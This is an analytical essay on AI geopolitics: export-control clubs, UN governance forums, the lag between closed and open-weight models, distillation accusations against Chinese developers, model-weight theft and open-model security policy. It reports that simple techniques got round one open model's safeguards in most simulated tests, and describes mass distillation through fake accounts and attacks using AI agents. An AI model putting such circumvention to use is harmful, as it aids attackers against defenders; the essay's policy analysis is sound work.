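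China argues that groups like Pax Silica split the world and leave smaller countries with fewer choices. Yao warns that export controls and technology alliances make cooperation harder, and rejects "a closed rule system defined by a small number of countries". The Chinese government calls AI "an international public good" in *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025).

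The complaint about costs is fair. A company in Brazil now needs to consider American rules on where its chips come from and who rents them, although Brazil had no part in writing those rules. But China, as the main target of the controls, also has an interest in the argument. It restricts exports of its own strategic goods, and it has not proposed rules that would force it to share its best closed models. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

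### The United Nations

The UN has the only forum on AI that includes the United States, China and almost every other country. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Both passed without a vote. The American resolution also included calls to help poorer countries, and the Chinese one included a call for a non-discriminatory business environment. However, such resolutions are only recommendations, so they do not oblige the United States to license chip exports or China to train foreign engineers.

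In September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence but cannot set rules. At the first full meeting of the Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, the two leading AI powers mostly argued about different things. The United States warned that heavy regulation would hold back discoveries, while China presented its cheap open-weight models as a way to reduce inequality. Neither offered other countries a guaranteed share of compute.

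More than twenty countries, including China, have joined a UN network for building AI skills. Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony and praised China's open models at the conference that followed. He said the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. The fund could pay for what neither Pax Silica nor WAICO currently guarantees, such as data-centre time for a Tanzanian hospital. In July it was still a plan, and it would need money from the rich countries that are competing over who gets the chips.

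## How long an AI club could keep its lead

A supplier club has leverage only while outsiders cannot get something similar elsewhere. India needed about twenty years to replace the engine technology that Russia withheld. With AI, outsiders catch up with any given model in months, but by then the leading companies have usually released a better one.

### The gap between closed and open models

The gap is easiest to measure with open-weight models, because anyone can test them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model on public sale, had reached the same score on a general index 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

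Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. The gap is wider for hacking, where a lead matters more for security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in the summer, found that the best open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October figure for hacking was six to seven months, though Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

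Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions. Open models lagged by four to six months on public questions but by eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI also gave six models realistic tasks from its own office. The closed models did best on well-defined work such as data analysis, and the open ones struggled even with that.

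All these figures compare publicly available models. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A club that shared unreleased models with its members would therefore have a longer lead than the figures indicate.

### How outsiders catch up

For most countries, the quickest way to get advanced AI is to use models with published weights. A Kenyan university with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro without anyone's permission. Companies in the club's own countries publish models too, as Amazon did with Ergo. The US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

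Chinese developers do not publish everything either. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba had launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. If more Chinese companies kept their best weights private, Kenya would fall further behind the frontier, but the American lead over China would stay the same.

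Distillation requires a large number of the stronger model's answers, but not its weights. Just Security recounts that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through over 24,000 fake accounts. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found researchers linked to the armed forces also training specialised models on the outputs of American ones.

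In September three US security agencies accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), calls distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), China's commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere distil models, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue against Chinese companies.

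Few people deny that Chinese companies distil American models, but they disagree about how much of the companies' progress this explains. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Lawfare reported that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that Kimi K3's performance could be "explained away by distillation". His opinion carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies complaining about distillation.

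The dates also partly support Ball. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 was available for only a few days in June and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Fable 5's answers could therefore probably have affected only the last stage of training, although the agencies say that Moonshot had also used many older models. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. This mistake is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, though it does not refute the main accusation.

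Keeping one model from outsiders achieves little if they can buy access to a similar one. Z.AI could not query Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. But the agencies say Z.AI collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month. Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview.

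Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right and the companies improve, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027.

Stealing a model's weights would close the gap at once, but there is little public evidence about such thefts. Axios mentions a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, but trade secrets are not the same as a working model. Meta's first Llama model is a closer precedent. Meta gave its weights only to approved researchers in 2023, but somebody posted them online within about a week. A government that stole a frontier model would have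 good reason to hide the theft, so the small number of known cases is not very reassuring. AISI's former chief scientist thinks the companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Stolen models go out of date, though, so a country that relied on theft would have to keep stealing newer ones to stay at the frontier.

Rivals can also make the same discoveries themselves. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Two American companies apparently reached similar abilities within weeks of each other. Chinese companies have much less compute. Since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, although Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Chinese companies are still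 only months behind, which suggests that they are good at research, copying or both.

Cheaper methods then make an AI ability available to more people. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### What a few months are worth

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon on its tasks, which are mostly about software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

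If outsiders follow the same path *L* months later, the leader's horizon is longer than theirs by a factor of

2^(*L*/3.6).

| Lag (*L*) | Factor | Outsiders' horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, December 2026) | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months (highest estimate for hacking) | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 10 months (highest estimate on private tests) | 6.9 | 4 hours |

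On the lowest estimate of the lag, outsiders can do tasks that take a person most of two working days when the leader can do tasks that take more than three. On the highest estimate, outsiders can do only half a day's work. These numbers are rough because most of the lag estimates come from other kinds of test. Mozilla used METR's own data and found a lag of 4.4 months, with the leader able to do tasks 1.74 times as long, which implies a doubling time of 5.5 months. At METR's newer rate, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long, so a lead of a given number of months gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster. Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can do was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models, and the lag would shrink if that continued.

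A lead of only a few months can still improve defence permanently, because a repaired flaw normally stays repaired. According to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, Project Glasswing's first partners had about five months before GLM-5.3 arrived with comparable hacking abilities. For example, if defenders know of 10,000 flaws and can repair 1,500 a month, a three-month lead lets them repair 4,500 before attackers get a similar model, while a seven-month lead lets them repair them all.

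The fixes also have to reach users. In a controlled test, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit browser flaws after the fixes became public but before users received the update. A power company that installs updates once a year would gain little from the head start.

Defenders outside the club gain even less, because they get the new ability at the same time as the attackers. A Brazilian bank benefits when an American company repairs software they both use, but nobody in the club has a reason to look for flaws in software the bank wrote for itself.

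In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (June 2026) took a warning from the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to mean that its cyber agencies no longer believed they could keep these abilities from malicious users. Over a year or two, they probably can't. But the debate isn't moot, because defenders can repair a lot of software in five months.

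### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The regimes for reactors and missiles controlled objects, whereas much of the spread of AI is hard for inspectors to see. Satellites can find a large data centre, but nobody can see from outside which model it is training or whether someone has copied that model. Distillation is hard to distinguish from ordinary use when a company spreads it over thousands of accounts. AI is easier to monitor on the supplier's own servers. Anthropic could count the exchanges it attributed to the three Chinese companies, while a country that sold a reactor could not see what the buyer's engineers did with their training.

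A country can also cut off access to an AI model much more easily than it can cut off nuclear supplies. The United States could put pressure on South Korea by threatening to stop reactor fuel, but a cutoff would have taken time to hurt, whereas it stopped the use of Fable 5 within hours. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The Khan network's customers still had to build centrifuge plants, while someone who downloads a model needs only the chips to run it. Published weights lose value as better models appear, which hurts a company that competes at the frontier but not a criminal for whom last year's model is good enough.

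Nuclear inspectors can use a physical difference between civil and military material. Most power reactors run on uranium with only a few per cent of the isotope that splits easily, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. The missile regime sets limits on payload and range. Hacking has no similar dividing line, because a defender looking for a flaw does nearly the same work as an attacker. The Next Web reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent when Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. Most of the improvement evidently came from general skills, such as programming, that Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product.

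AI controls also go out of date faster than missile controls. The missile regime has kept its main thresholds since 1987, and a rocket that met them then is still dangerous. The Wassenaar Arrangement can take three years to add a technology to its lists. If METR's trend continued that long, the time horizon would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold. Limits on training compute weaken over time because better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months. MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project would require approval for training runs above 10²⁷ calculations. If the compute needed kept halving at that rate, a model that takes eight times the limit to train today could be matched within the limit in two years.

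The comparison works better for chips, which customers cannot copy and have to keep replacing. A club that wants to stay ahead therefore has to rely more on compute and money than on secrecy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that open developers' long-term prospects also depend more on economics than on ability. A company that gives its weights away may struggle to earn enough to train the next model.

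### Whether restricting open models makes people safer

Supporters of open models argue that restrictions would mainly hurt defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models also allow safety research that needs the weights, some of which AISI's own researchers do. Users can keep their data private and work offline. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who use a small model on their phones, without a signal, to diagnose diseased cassava plants.

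Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. His objection is convincing for hospitals, but less so for a technology company with its own security engineers, like Hugging Face.

The safeguards on open models are weak. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in this result. But AISI, which does not sell models, also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model.

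There is less evidence of actual harm. By 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took this as an argument against banning open models. But a month is a short time, and it is hard to know which model an attacker used. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for misuse, but nobody keeps such records for a model on a criminal's own computer.

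On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Some attackers used cheap open models, while others bought illicitly resold access to models, so blocking access to open models would have stopped only some of the attacks. The centre said that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

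This evidence supports testing the most capable open models before publication and delaying the release of any that would give attackers a large new advantage, but it does not justify a general ban on open models. A developer can still publish a model after waiting three months, but cannot undo its publication. The White House's framework for reviewing new models reportedly does not cover open ones so far.

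A delay would work only if Chinese developers joined in. The best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one, so restricting only American models would take Ergo off the market and leave attackers with a better Chinese model. The Chinese government might have reasons to cooperate, since criminals can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese companies too. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models. Countries outside the club have no say over what Moonshot or Amazon publishes, so strengthening their own defences is more practical for them.
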